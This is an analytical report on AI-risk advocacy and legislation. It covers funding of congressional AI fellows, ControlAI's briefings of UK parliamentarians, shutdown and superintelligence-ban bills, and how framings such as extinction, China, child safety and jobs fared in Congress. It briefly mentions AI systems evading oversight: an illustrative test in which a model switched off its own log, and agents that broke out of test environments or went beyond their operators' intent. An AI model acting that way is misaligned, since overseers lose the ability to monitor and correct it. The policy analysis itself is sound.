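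In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a 2023 Politico article, Bordelon reported that this money was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows. Critics feared that the wider network around the fellows would draw Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict technology companies sooner. In the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight made the broader objection that fellows have a conflict of interest when they work on policies that matter to their funder.

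The Washington Examiner gives the example of Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who hosted a Horizon fellow and introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign buyers of advanced chips. Many effective altruists support limits on chip exports to China. But Banks's office did not say whether the fellow had worked on the bill, and a senator who is tough on China might have introduced it anyway.

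Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions, does not select fellows for their ideology, and leaves their work entirely to the host office. It has placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, and some fellows have published criticisms of apocalyptic arguments about AI. This is a good answer to the charge that donors direct the fellows' work, but it is less convincing on subtler influences. People who already worry about AI may be more likely to apply, and a fellow who hopes to work next for a think tank with the same donors may hesitate to criticise the donors' views. Congress could avoid the problem by paying for fellows itself.

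#### Campaign groups

Campaign groups are easier for an aide to judge because they usually say openly what they want. ControlAI, for example, briefs parliamentarians on extinction risk as part of a public campaign. But these groups depend on donors who share their concerns and might struggle to raise money if the danger seemed small. An aide can disagree with a group's demand and still find its evidence useful, or agree with the demand and find the evidence weak, so it makes sense to check the two separately.

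An aide should also check whether several briefers have the same funder. If one foundation supports a fellowship, a think tank and a campaign group, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected experts. The same is true of a company and its trade association. Issue One's *Big Tech Injects Huge Sums Into Influence Operations* (2026) counted $20 million in lobbying by 11 technology companies and their associations in the first three months of the year.

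### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Khlaaf and West (2025) work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they object to how advice is funded and also argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have taken over a decision that belongs to the public. Their main concern is military AI, but the argument also applies to briefings on frontier AI.

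Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis, concluded that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate risks and leave the risk threshold to public decision-makers. The threshold is the level of risk above which someone has to act, and without one, nobody can say whether a reactor is safe enough. Engineers can estimate how often a reactor will fail, but they cannot calculate how much risk people should accept. For example, society might consider one person disabled for a year worse than 365 people each disabled for a day, although the number of lost days is the same.

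Elected bodies have mostly not set such thresholds for AI. Khlaaf and West argue that companies and safety groups set their own instead, citing a race with China and speculative existential risks as justification. Khlaaf and West also consider the companies' standards too vague to test. In established safety engineering, a system with the highest rating may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. AI companies, by contrast, aim to show that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without saying what counts as one or how unlikely it has to be. Khlaaf and West want legislatures, courts and civic groups to set the thresholds together.

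An episode in October 2026 offers some support for this argument. The draft bill with the $1 billion damage threshold, which company lobbyists were circulating in Congress, turned out to be Anthropic's. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge to stop a model, and the judge would have to consider how a ban would harm the developer, users and the public. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

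But Calvin's criticism also shows that companies and safety groups do not always act together. Many safety advocates attacked Anthropic's draft bill, and the company promised to revise part of it. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said policymakers had wanted to see the company's ideas written as a bill (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Congress would still have had to vote on the bill.

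The draft's wording also resembles SB 53, a law passed by California's elected legislators, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). This is only a partial defence, because accepting a number for one purpose does not mean accepting it for another. California uses its definition of catastrophic risk to decide what companies must plan for and disclose, whereas the draft would have used a similar one to limit when the government could stop a model.

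The best reply to Khlaaf and West is that legislators cannot debate a threshold until someone proposes one and estimates the risk. Loss of control has no long record of accidents, so the estimate has to rely heavily on specialists' judgement. Khlaaf and West also make a judgement when they dismiss existential risks as speculative. Starr's division of labour would still help here. An adviser can estimate the chance of a disaster and suggest a limit, but should tell the member that elected politicians should choose the limit.

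### What an adviser should disclose

An adviser should tell an office who pays for the work and whether the funder would gain from the proposal. A company should disclose when a rule would cost its rivals more than itself, and a fellow should say where their salary comes from.

The adviser should also describe the range of expert opinion and where their own view falls within it. Quoting one optimist and one pessimist can mislead if most specialists agree with one of them, so a survey is better where a good one exists. Finally, the adviser should make clear where the evidence ends and the recommendation begins. A campaigner could do all of this in one paragraph about the invented safety report:

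> A foundation concerned about AI risk funds our work. In the company's own test, the model switched off its log in 4 of 100 runs. Some specialists see this as an early sign of loss of control, while others think the test was too artificial to show much. We recommend that Congress require companies to report such results, because we think the information is worth the cost. Someone who worries more about the burden on small companies could accept the same evidence and still vote against the bill.

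A legislative assistant who has to cut the adviser's note to one sentence will probably remove the disclosures first. Attaching them to the claims helps, as with the phrase "in the company's own test." The phrase "the campaign group recommends" is just as short and shows the member whose opinion it is.

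## What came of briefing parliamentarians on extinction risk?

The best documented attempt to brief politicians on extinction risk is the campaign group ControlAI's work in the United Kingdom, which began in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. ControlAI openly wants governments to ban the development of superintelligence, and most of the figures on its success come from the group itself or people close to it.

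### How the meetings worked

García Martínez, who leads the group's work with UK parliamentarians, described the method in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025). She first looked for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI. This was slow, so she also wrote to people who had never heard of the group, and more of them agreed to meet than she expected. When someone did not reply, she wrote again, because success often depended on her message being at the top of an inbox at the right moment.

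Parliamentarians who accepted got a briefing of about 45 minutes, usually from two ControlAI staff. The briefers explained the risk, took questions and asked the parliamentarian to support a public statement. At the end they asked whether a colleague might also want a meeting. They later asked supporters to do more, such as speak publicly or propose a change to a bill.

The statement has three short paragraphs. The first says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority. The second praises specialised AI, such as systems for science and medicine, and warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The third calls on the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems.

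In a follow-up article, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez counted 140 first briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. She met the parliamentarian in 126 of them and only staff in the other 14. Members of the House of Commons (MPs) made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland 22%.

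#### What the briefers think worked

In the early meetings, 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI. One staffer thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". García Martínez therefore prioritized plain language, avoiding jargon and relying on phrases that a member could repeat, such as "AI is grown, not built". This phrase means that developers train a system on large amounts of data instead of writing its abilities line by line, so they do not fully understand how it works. Many parliamentarians were surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users, no engineer programmed it to do so.

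García Martínez also let AI developers make the most alarming claim, that AI could cause human extinction. She gave parliamentarians the 2023 expert statement on extinction risk with its list of signatories, who include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. When a campaigner makes the same claim, the listener will ask how it could happen and has little reason to trust the answer. Some parliamentarians suspected the executives of exaggerating to attract investment. She replied that independent scientists had signed too, and that some company employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out.

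The third lesson came from a parliamentarian who interrupted her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" In later meetings, she mentioned possible actions sooner. Suhay and colleagues likewise advise scientists to arrive with a clear request.

García Martínez distrusted compliments because politicians are usually polite. She paid more attention to whether people signed or offered introductions, which is a better measure than friendliness. But she did not test each part of her approach separately, so it is unclear whether the plain language, the famous names or the persistence accounted for her results.

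### How many signed

Before the campaign, ControlAI showed its statement to several MPs and staffers. They all predicted that nobody would support a text "with the word extinction in it", and García Martínez almost believed them.

By May 2025, about one in three of the lawmakers she had met supported the statement. A year later it had 125 supporters, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures, according to an evaluation by lgonza and a co-author on the Effective Altruism Forum. The prediction was wrong, and an adviser who had followed it would have dropped the word needlessly.

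The evaluation also reports more than 160 meetings and a conversion rate of about 48.5%. The rate covers only people who did not already support the campaign when they met ControlAI, so it excludes anyone who signed by email without a meeting or in person before the meeting started. If all 160 meetings were first meetings with parliamentarians, the rate accounts for about 78 of the 125 supporters, and the other 47 or so signed in one of these other ways. The true number is probably higher than 47, since some meetings were with staff or were follow-ups.

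The evaluators estimate that emails from constituents account for only five to ten of those signatures. Others may have come through colleagues. García Martínez reports that the first supporters were the hardest to find, and that support grew steadily until the campaign had 40 to 50 of them. After that, supporters began introducing her to other members, who found it easier to sign once they saw trusted names on the list.

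The same effect may explain why the conversion rate rose. If one in three of the first 70 signed and the overall rate reached 48.5% after 160 meetings, about 60% of the later meetings must have led to a signature. Part of the increase could also come from a change in how the group counted, or from early contacts who signed months after their briefing.

### What happened in Parliament

The House of Lords debated superintelligence twice in January 2026, and one of the debates was about an international moratorium. On 8 January a peer urged the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in the UK and seek an international ban, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026*. Such debates put ministers' answers on the record but do not change the law.

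#### The shutdown amendment

In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a supporter of the campaign, proposed adding a new clause to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. He worked on it with the group, as ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* acknowledges, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. The clause, printed in full in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would have allowed ministers to take powers to shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one, during an emergency. They could have used these powers only when an AI system was causing or contributing to a failure of important computer networks that posed a catastrophic risk. Data centres would have had to install equipment for obeying a shutdown order and practise using it. The government would have had to report every six months on possible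 causes of such emergencies, including "superintelligent AI".

The House of Commons considered Sobel's clause on 16 June along with many others, but never voted on it. MPs voted on three other proposals, rejected all of them and then passed the bill, according to a summary by Valerie Vaz MP. The bill went to the House of Lords, where members were still proposing changes in August, as UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows. At the end of November the government was still promising to pass the bill.

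The idea of a shutdown power has some support beyond ControlAI's coalition. In November, a Commons committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which listed a "power to stop" among the gaps in British AI law. But the committee began its argument with recent incidents in which AI agents had broken out of test environments, so its interest may have had little to do with the campaign.

#### The bill to ban superintelligence

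On 8 September 2026 Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted with the help of a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The bill would make it a crime to develop superintelligence in the UK, restrict the technologies that might lead to it and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. It defines superintelligence as a system able to seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities, as quoted in Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

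Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the bill. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. The government said it was "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

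The bill was due to have its second reading, the first debate on its general principles, on 13 November. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists 22 bills from individual members for that day, but Sobel's is not among them. Such bills rarely become law, because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support.

The statement's demand for binding regulation of the most powerful systems has not succeeded either. When peers asked about AI legislation in July 2026, a government minister pointed to a planned "regulation for growth Bill".

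### How strong is the evidence?

ControlAI's campaign had no control group, so nobody knows how many of the 125 would have taken a similar position without it as AI became more prominent in the news. The peer who called on 8 January for a ban told the House of a lifelong interest in the subject that began with a book. García Martínez herself names the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development as outside influences.

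The evaluators reply that parliamentarians have acknowledged extinction risk this strongly only in the UK, which in their view makes ControlAI the major cause. This is convincing for the signatures, since parliamentarians could not have signed a statement without being offered one, but less convincing for the beliefs behind them. Britain also hosted the first AI safety summit and has its own AI Security Institute, so its politicians had other reasons to take an interest.

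The parliamentarians who came to the meetings had also selected themselves. According to Andrea (2026) of ControlAI, the group contacted all UK lawmakers, of whom Westminster alone has more than 1,400, but by February 2026 it had briefed parliamentarians only 126 times. Someone who gives 45 minutes to an unfamiliar group that warns about AI is probably more open to the message than the average member. An adviser therefore shouldn't expect half of all MPs to sign after a briefing.

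#### What a signature means

A politician risks little by signing, and the wording makes it easier. The first paragraph reports what other people have said about extinction, so a member can sign without sharing their view. An MP enthusiastic about medical AI can agree with the second paragraph, and a Labour MP can read the third as a reminder of the government's own promise. The 125 signatures therefore don't show how many politicians believe that AI could end humanity.

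The evaluators rate the request as fairly demanding, because a member has to take a public position on a new and controversial subject. They also count 20 public statements on extinction risk that resulted from the briefings. The September letter is better evidence than the original statement, since more than 70 parliamentarians endorsed a ban in it. Some of them may never have been briefed, but the letter shows that the campaign's support went beyond a vague call for regulation.

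#### The comparison with other campaigns

The evaluators compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient. Both evaluators belong to the Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI also had a chance to comment on the draft. The evaluators disclosed all this and invited criticism, but they used their findings to recommend that donors give ControlAI more money.

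The evaluators' main measure favours ControlAI because it counts MPs and other lawmakers together. About half of ControlAI's 93 Westminster supporters are MPs, while two of the fastest rival campaigns counted only MPs. The table uses the evaluators' figures and adds a rate for MPs alone.

| Campaign | What lawmakers supported | All lawmakers per year | MPs per year | Staff working on Parliament |
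|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI (2024) | Statement on superintelligence | 94 | About 35 | About 3 |
| Zero Hour (2020) | A climate and nature bill | 45 | About 35 | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge (2011) | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | 87 | 3–5 |
| The Big Ask (2005) | A motion for a climate law | 118 | 118 | 10–20 |

Counting only MPs, ControlAI was no faster than Zero Hour and much slower than the People's Pledge. The efficiency claim is also uncertain, because ControlAI gained about 31 lawmakers a year per parliamentary staff member, while Zero Hour gained between 22 and 45, depending on whether it had two such staff or one. ControlAI's rate also depends on the start date. The evaluators count 16 months from December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first briefings to September. Over 20 months, the rate for all lawmakers falls from 94 a year to 75.

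The evaluators' best reply is that ControlAI started with fewer advantages. The People's Pledge had a sympathetic press and experienced political insiders, and Boris Johnson signed it within ten days. Zero Hour began after Parliament had already adopted a net zero target. Before ControlAI's campaign, the evaluators found only one sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on AI extinction risk, US Representative Ted Lieu. A new subject is harder to explain, but legislators may find it easier to support before the parties have taken sides.

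The evaluators also concede that gathering signatures is not the same as changing policy. The Climate Change Act of 2008 followed The Big Ask, and the People's Pledge contributed to the referendum on leaving the European Union. ControlAI has no comparable result so far, though it has had much less time than The Big Ask did.

### Canada and Washington

One ControlAI employee in Canada met about 100 lawmakers in nine months. According to Andrea, this led to a series of hearings on AI risk and superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament. A hearing is a stronger commitment than a signature because it takes up a committee's time. However, the witnesses included staff from ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and other organisations concerned about extinction. The hearings show that these groups gained access, but it is harder to establish whether they persuaded anyone.

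In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months. The evaluators give no conversion rate for these meetings. In the UK, nine in ten first briefings reached a parliamentarian, but in Washington the group more often had to rely on an aide to repeat the argument to the member. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that legislators in both countries have taken up the idea of a ban. Out-Law, however, expected the American version to fail in a Republican Congress that favours AI development.

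The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, found that many congressional offices lacked basic information about AI. García Martínez quotes an account by one of its advocates, who writes as Mass_Driver. In December 2024, at least five offices, including some belonging to members of the Judiciary Committee, were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. In February 2025, a representative did not know that people cannot simply read a large language model to see how it works. In April 2025, the director of a district office asked for material to help explain what a data centre is.

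Mass_Driver was arguing for more spending on advocacy and less on research, and these are a few striking examples rather than a survey. Still, they suggest that a briefer who has no hope of winning support for a ban can be useful by telling offices about specific problems Congress can fix, such as a gap in whistleblower law.

### Did the briefings influence the prime minister?

On 30 November 2026 Burnham told senior MPs on the Liaison Committee that nations must agree on the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He promised to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek an agreement called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

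Part of this matches what ControlAI's supporters had asked for. In a September letter, they urged Burnham to use the G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement, and Sobel made the same request in an article for PoliticsHome. ControlAI had also briefed the prime minister's office by May 2026. But Burnham did not propose a ban, and his published statement doesn't mention extinction or superintelligence.

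Burnham gave other sources for his concern. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he referred to recent conversations with the AI Security Institute and the leaders of AI companies. The institute had written to him the day before, and its directors warned that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model always acts as its developers intend (quoted in Faisal, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, 2026). Burnham had also spoken that weekend to the head of Anthropic and the chair of Google DeepMind.

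The government had been worried about loss of control for some time. In February 2025, when ControlAI's campaign was only a few months old, Peter Kyle, then science secretary, said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". García Martínez later quoted that speech in her briefings, so in this case the government helped the campaign. In December 2025 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that it must take the possibility of superintelligence seriously. His September statement, *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), described several incidents that summer in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended.

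The timing also makes the institute's letter the more likely immediate cause. Burnham had received the parliamentarians' letter 11 weeks earlier, and the government had rejected its main request. ControlAI also had little direct access to ministers. The evaluators found records of at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters between late 2024 and late 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

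*The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, an essay from inside ControlAI, criticises that community for repeatedly finding alternatives to telling policymakers plainly about extinction. One reader commented that it was still unclear whether campaigning for a moratorium worked better than building support for the AI Security Institute. Burnham's statement slightly favours the reader's side, because the adviser he cited was the institute.

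The briefings could still have helped indirectly. A prime minister takes less political risk in warning about AI when more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties have already done so. This kind of influence is plausible, but it would leave little evidence.

Better evidence could come from emails and early drafts from the prime minister's office, which might show whether officials used ControlAI's material or discussed the September letter. Burnham's advisers could also say, in separate interviews, what changed his mind and whether they had counted the campaign's supporters. Distinctive wording from the group's briefings in an official draft would be a strong sign that officials had used them.

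ControlAI could run a fairer test of future briefings by listing MPs it has not yet contacted, approaching a random half of them, and waiting six months before approaching the rest. Comparing what all the MPs in each half said and did in Parliament during those six months, including those who declined a meeting, would show how much the outreach had changed.

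## Which framings of AI risk led to hearings, bills and laws?

A legislature can show interest in an AI risk at five levels of commitment: statements, hearings, bills, votes and laws. A senator can make a statement in a few minutes without anyone's permission. A hearing needs a committee chair's agreement and takes a morning. Any member can introduce a bill, but most bills never get a vote. A federal law needs both chambers and usually the president's signature. A framing can be popular at one level and absent from the next, so each level needs its own count.

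Most published counts of government activity on AI don't sort it by framing. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) counted 173 pieces of legislation in the Congress of 2019–2020 that focused on or mentioned AI. Committees commissioned 70 reports on the subject, and the Congressional Research Service published 243 that at least mentioned it. Together, these three figures were more than triple the previous Congress's total. But a bill to fund AI research and a bill to ban a use of AI each add one to such a count. State AI laws rose from one in 2016 to more than 131 in 2024, according to figures cited by Migineishvili and colleagues, but that count doesn't separate framings either. Comparing extinction, rivalry with China, harm to children, misuse and jobs therefore requires following individual hearings and bills.

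### Extinction

The extinction framing reached the Senate before its best-known text was published. On 16 May 2023, a Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, questioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, 2023). The Center for AI Safety announced the expert statement ranking extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war two weeks later (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023), so the statement can't have prompted the hearing. The sudden popularity of ChatGPT, then six months old, is a more likely cause.

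At that hearing, Blumenthal reminded Altman of an earlier warning that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Within seconds, he shifted from extinction to unemployment, suggesting that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, "which is really my biggest nightmare". Senators of both parties broadly agreed that AI needed regulation but reached no firm conclusions about how, according to CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* (2023).

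The subcommittee's next hearing on AI, on 25 July, focused much more on catastrophe. The witnesses in the U.S. Senate's *Oversight of A.I.* were Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Russell noted in *Written Testimony* that all three had signed the extinction statement. He warned that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that match or exceed people in every relevant ability, could lead to human extinction if nobody knew how to control them.

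Russell asked for companies to be licensed, for a new agency to regulate them, and for any system that copied itself or broke into other computers to be taken off the market immediately. But he conceded that nobody yet knew how to write a safety criterion that would prohibit only the systems that pose an existential risk, so senators had no test for that risk that they could put into a law.

Senator Richard Blumenthal opened the July hearing by calling for "real laws, enforceable laws", including licensing and outside testing, according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. Congress has not passed a licensing law, but policymakers voiced the warnings more often. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) concluded that many American policymakers recognised the potential for extreme risks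 from both misuse and loss of control.

#### What remained in the Senate roadmap

In May 2024 the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, two senators from each party led by then majority leader Chuck Schumer, published a roadmap for AI legislation. Before writing it, the group held three briefings for senators and nine forums with more than 150 experts. One forum was on safeguarding against AI risks.

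None of the group's recommendations mentions extinction, though the introduction lists "potential doomsday scenarios" among several concerns. The closest recommendation, in the national security chapter, encourages committees to define AGI better, assess how likely it is and how large its risks would be, and develop a policy framework from that analysis.

On AGI, the senators mostly asked for further study, which put no duty on any company. That was a reasonable response to witnesses who could not yet say which systems were dangerous. The senators were more definite about other subjects, asking committees to "develop legislation" on AI-made images of child sexual abuse and calling for at least $32 billion a year for civilian AI research and development.

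Bills came later. In June 2025 Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, announced an AGI Safety Act. That September, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would require developers to let the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers including loss of control. The annual defence law of December 2025 required the Pentagon to create a steering committee to plan for advanced AI, including AGI. The provision is perhaps the closest thing to a federal law on the subject, but it governs the Pentagon's planning and does not regulate developers.

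In September 2026, amid a surge of public attention, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban.

#### What witnesses and senators took for granted

Senators can accept a frightening account of AI and still believe they can do little about it. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for such beliefs in all six "Oversight of AI" hearings that Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, which produced 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, marked passages of one to six lines, and grouped the passages into themes.

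Three assumptions came up repeatedly: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies advance American values by building it. Industry witnesses put these ideas forward and senators repeated them, sometimes without the original caveats. Altman hoped that AI would one day help cure cancer but said current systems could not do so. At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

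Leach argues that these assumptions favour the industry. A pause is pointless if AI is unstoppable. Blumenthal compared AI development to a gold rush and said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." Strict rules also look foreign if light ones are considered the American way. The head of one technology company contrasted America's "market-driven" approach with Europe's rights-based approach and China's state-directed one.

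The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. Leach coded the hearings alone, set out to find ideas that served the industry, and did not count how often anyone rejected them. Russell rejected one when he told the subcommittee in writing that he "strongly" disagreed with people who thought it was too late to regulate AI. Leach also cites Russell's estimate that AGI could be worth $14 quadrillion as an example of unsupported optimism. But in his written testimony, Russell explained the figure as the value of raising living standards everywhere to a respectable level, and he used it to show why investors would be so hard to slow down.

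The number of industry witnesses is also uncertain. Leach writes that industry supplied ten of 16 participants but lists 21 people in an appendix. Leach labels eight of the 21 only as current members of the technology industry. Including former employees and researchers with ties to companies raises the number to 13, but several of those, such as Bengio and the former OpenAI employee William Saunders, came to warn about the technology. Because the study stops at the hearings, it cannot show whether these assumptions, the companies' lobbying or a crowded Senate calendar did more to prevent a law.

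### Rivalry with China

Rivalry with China has been part of Congress's discussions of AI throughout. The group that wrote the roadmap organised the first classified briefing on AI for all senators in the summer of 2023. The roadmap's recommendations mention the Chinese Communist Party in passages on driverless cars, social scoring and even data centres' energy use.

Framing AI as a race with China can support opposite requests. Some members use it to argue for keeping advanced chips away from China, and others to argue against regulating American companies. At a House hearing in May 2025, Republicans criticised Europe's AI Act and stressed the need to stay ahead of China, according to Hendrix (2025) in *Transcript*, published by Tech Policy Press. A Senate hearing under Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, was similar. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*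 that almost nobody mentioned catastrophic risk. Some speakers used the race as a reason to sell chips abroad, since foreign buyers might otherwise learn to make their own.

The House select committee on China held a hearing in June 2025 titled "Authoritarians and Algorithms: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Most of the discussion contrasted democracy with authoritarianism, but in *Congress Asks Better Questions* Mowshowitz also noted some excellent questions about AGI. Krishnamoorthi said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released "until we know it's safe". Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reported that Representative Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, cited a witness's testimony that superintelligence was among the largest existential threats.

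A hearing about China gave members time to discuss loss of control over AI, but the committee that held it cannot send bills to the floor.

The strongest measures under this framing have come from the executive branch. In October 2022, the Commerce Department began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China, using powers Congress had given it in 2018. This was before ChatGPT came out, so the 2023 briefings can't have caused it. Policy has since both loosened and tightened. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. In November 2026, a new rule closed a gap by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

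Congress has had more trouble agreeing on chips. In 2025 the Senate added Jim Banks's bill to give American chip buyers priority to its version of the annual defence bill, but negotiators removed it from the final text. The Washington Sun reported that in early December 2026 members were again considering stricter chip controls for that year's defence bill.

### Harm to children and fake sexual images

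The clearest success in Congress is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Websites must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The Senate passed the bill unanimously and the House passed it by 409 votes to 2. As of February 2026, it was the only enacted law in the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). The tracker covers selected topics, so it omits other laws that deal partly with AI, such as defence acts.

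The bill had several advantages besides its subject. Teenagers whose classmates had made fake nude pictures of them could tell members exactly what had happened. The request was specific, and large platforms such as Meta supported it. The law also applies to a real nude photograph posted by a former partner, so members did not have to understand AI to see its purpose.

However, the TAKE IT DOWN Act does little about frontier AI. It puts duties on the people who post images and the websites that host them. It does not require a company that trains a model to test it, publish anything or report an accident. An adviser who wants rules for frontier developers should not count this law as progress towards them.

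Broader bills to protect children have moved more slowly. The Senate voted 91 to 3 in July 2024 for the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to take more care over how their products affect minors, but the House never voted on it. In October 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act to ban AI companion chatbots for minors. These bills concern the same or similar victims as the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but they would change how companies design and sell their products.

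### Biological weapons and hacking

Misuse fits easily into the work of existing committees, because members who oversee homeland security or the armed forces already deal with weapons and hackers. In July 2023, two senators, one from each party, introduced a bill that would have required the health department to assess whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group accepted that AI could make bioweapons more dangerous. It asked committees to consider the recommendations of two national commissions and to stop adversaries from acquiring what they would need for an AI-assisted bioweapons programme.

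On 17 December 2025, two subcommittees of the House Homeland Security Committee questioned Logan Graham, who led the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities. A month earlier, the company had reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The hearing therefore combined two framings of AI risk, misuse and rivalry with China. The attack influenced the hearing's timing at least as much as any briefing did.

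Congress has not since passed a law requiring developers to guard against such misuse. The framing has been more successful in the states, where legislators have used weapons and cyberattacks to define the catastrophes that frontier AI companies must plan for.

### Jobs

In October 2025 Sanders published a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade. In a Senate speech in February 2026, he said the most profound technological revolution in history was beginning (Congressional Record, 2026). He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced a bill to halt construction of new AI data centres. A more modest bill from Hawley and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would require large companies to report layoffs caused by AI. Neither bill has become law.

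Jobs are the only framing with a detailed count of speeches. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched these for words related to AI and automation, which left 19,411 speeches. They then used a Google model to pick out the speeches that connected AI to work and record what each speaker thought should happen. A researcher checked 538 speeches by hand, and the model's relevance labels matched the researcher's in 97.8% of cases.

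| | 2023 | January to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches about AI, as a share of all speeches | 1.06% | 1.70% |
| Speeches linking AI to work, as a share of speeches about AI | 18.0% | 33.8% |
| Speeches linking AI to work, as a share of all speeches | 0.19% | 0.57% |

The last row multiplies the first two. Talk of AI and work roughly tripled, but it was still only about one speech in 175.

Of the responses that speakers proposed, 55.2% involved investing in AI or helping people adopt it, 21.8% regulation or restriction, 20.6% training, and 2.3% compensation for workers. More talk did not mean more demand for protection. Speakers in the United States, among other countries, leaned strongly towards seeing AI as an opportunity. A member who brings up jobs may therefore want to subsidise data centres rather than limit them.

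Speakers who described AI as a threat to workers mostly favoured regulation, while those who described it as an opportunity mostly favoured investment. A speaker's party predicts both the description and the remedy, so this pattern doesn't show that describing AI as a threat makes legislators regulate it. Radical-left speakers called AI a threat to work in about nine in ten of their speeches with a clear view, compared with about a third for conservatives. Socialists may have wanted to regulate employers long before they heard about AI.

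Chueri and Törnberg used only floor debates from each country's lower house, so for Congress their count leaves out Senate speeches, such as Sanders's, and all committee hearings, where much of the discussion of AI takes place.

### Why the Senate voted 99 to 1

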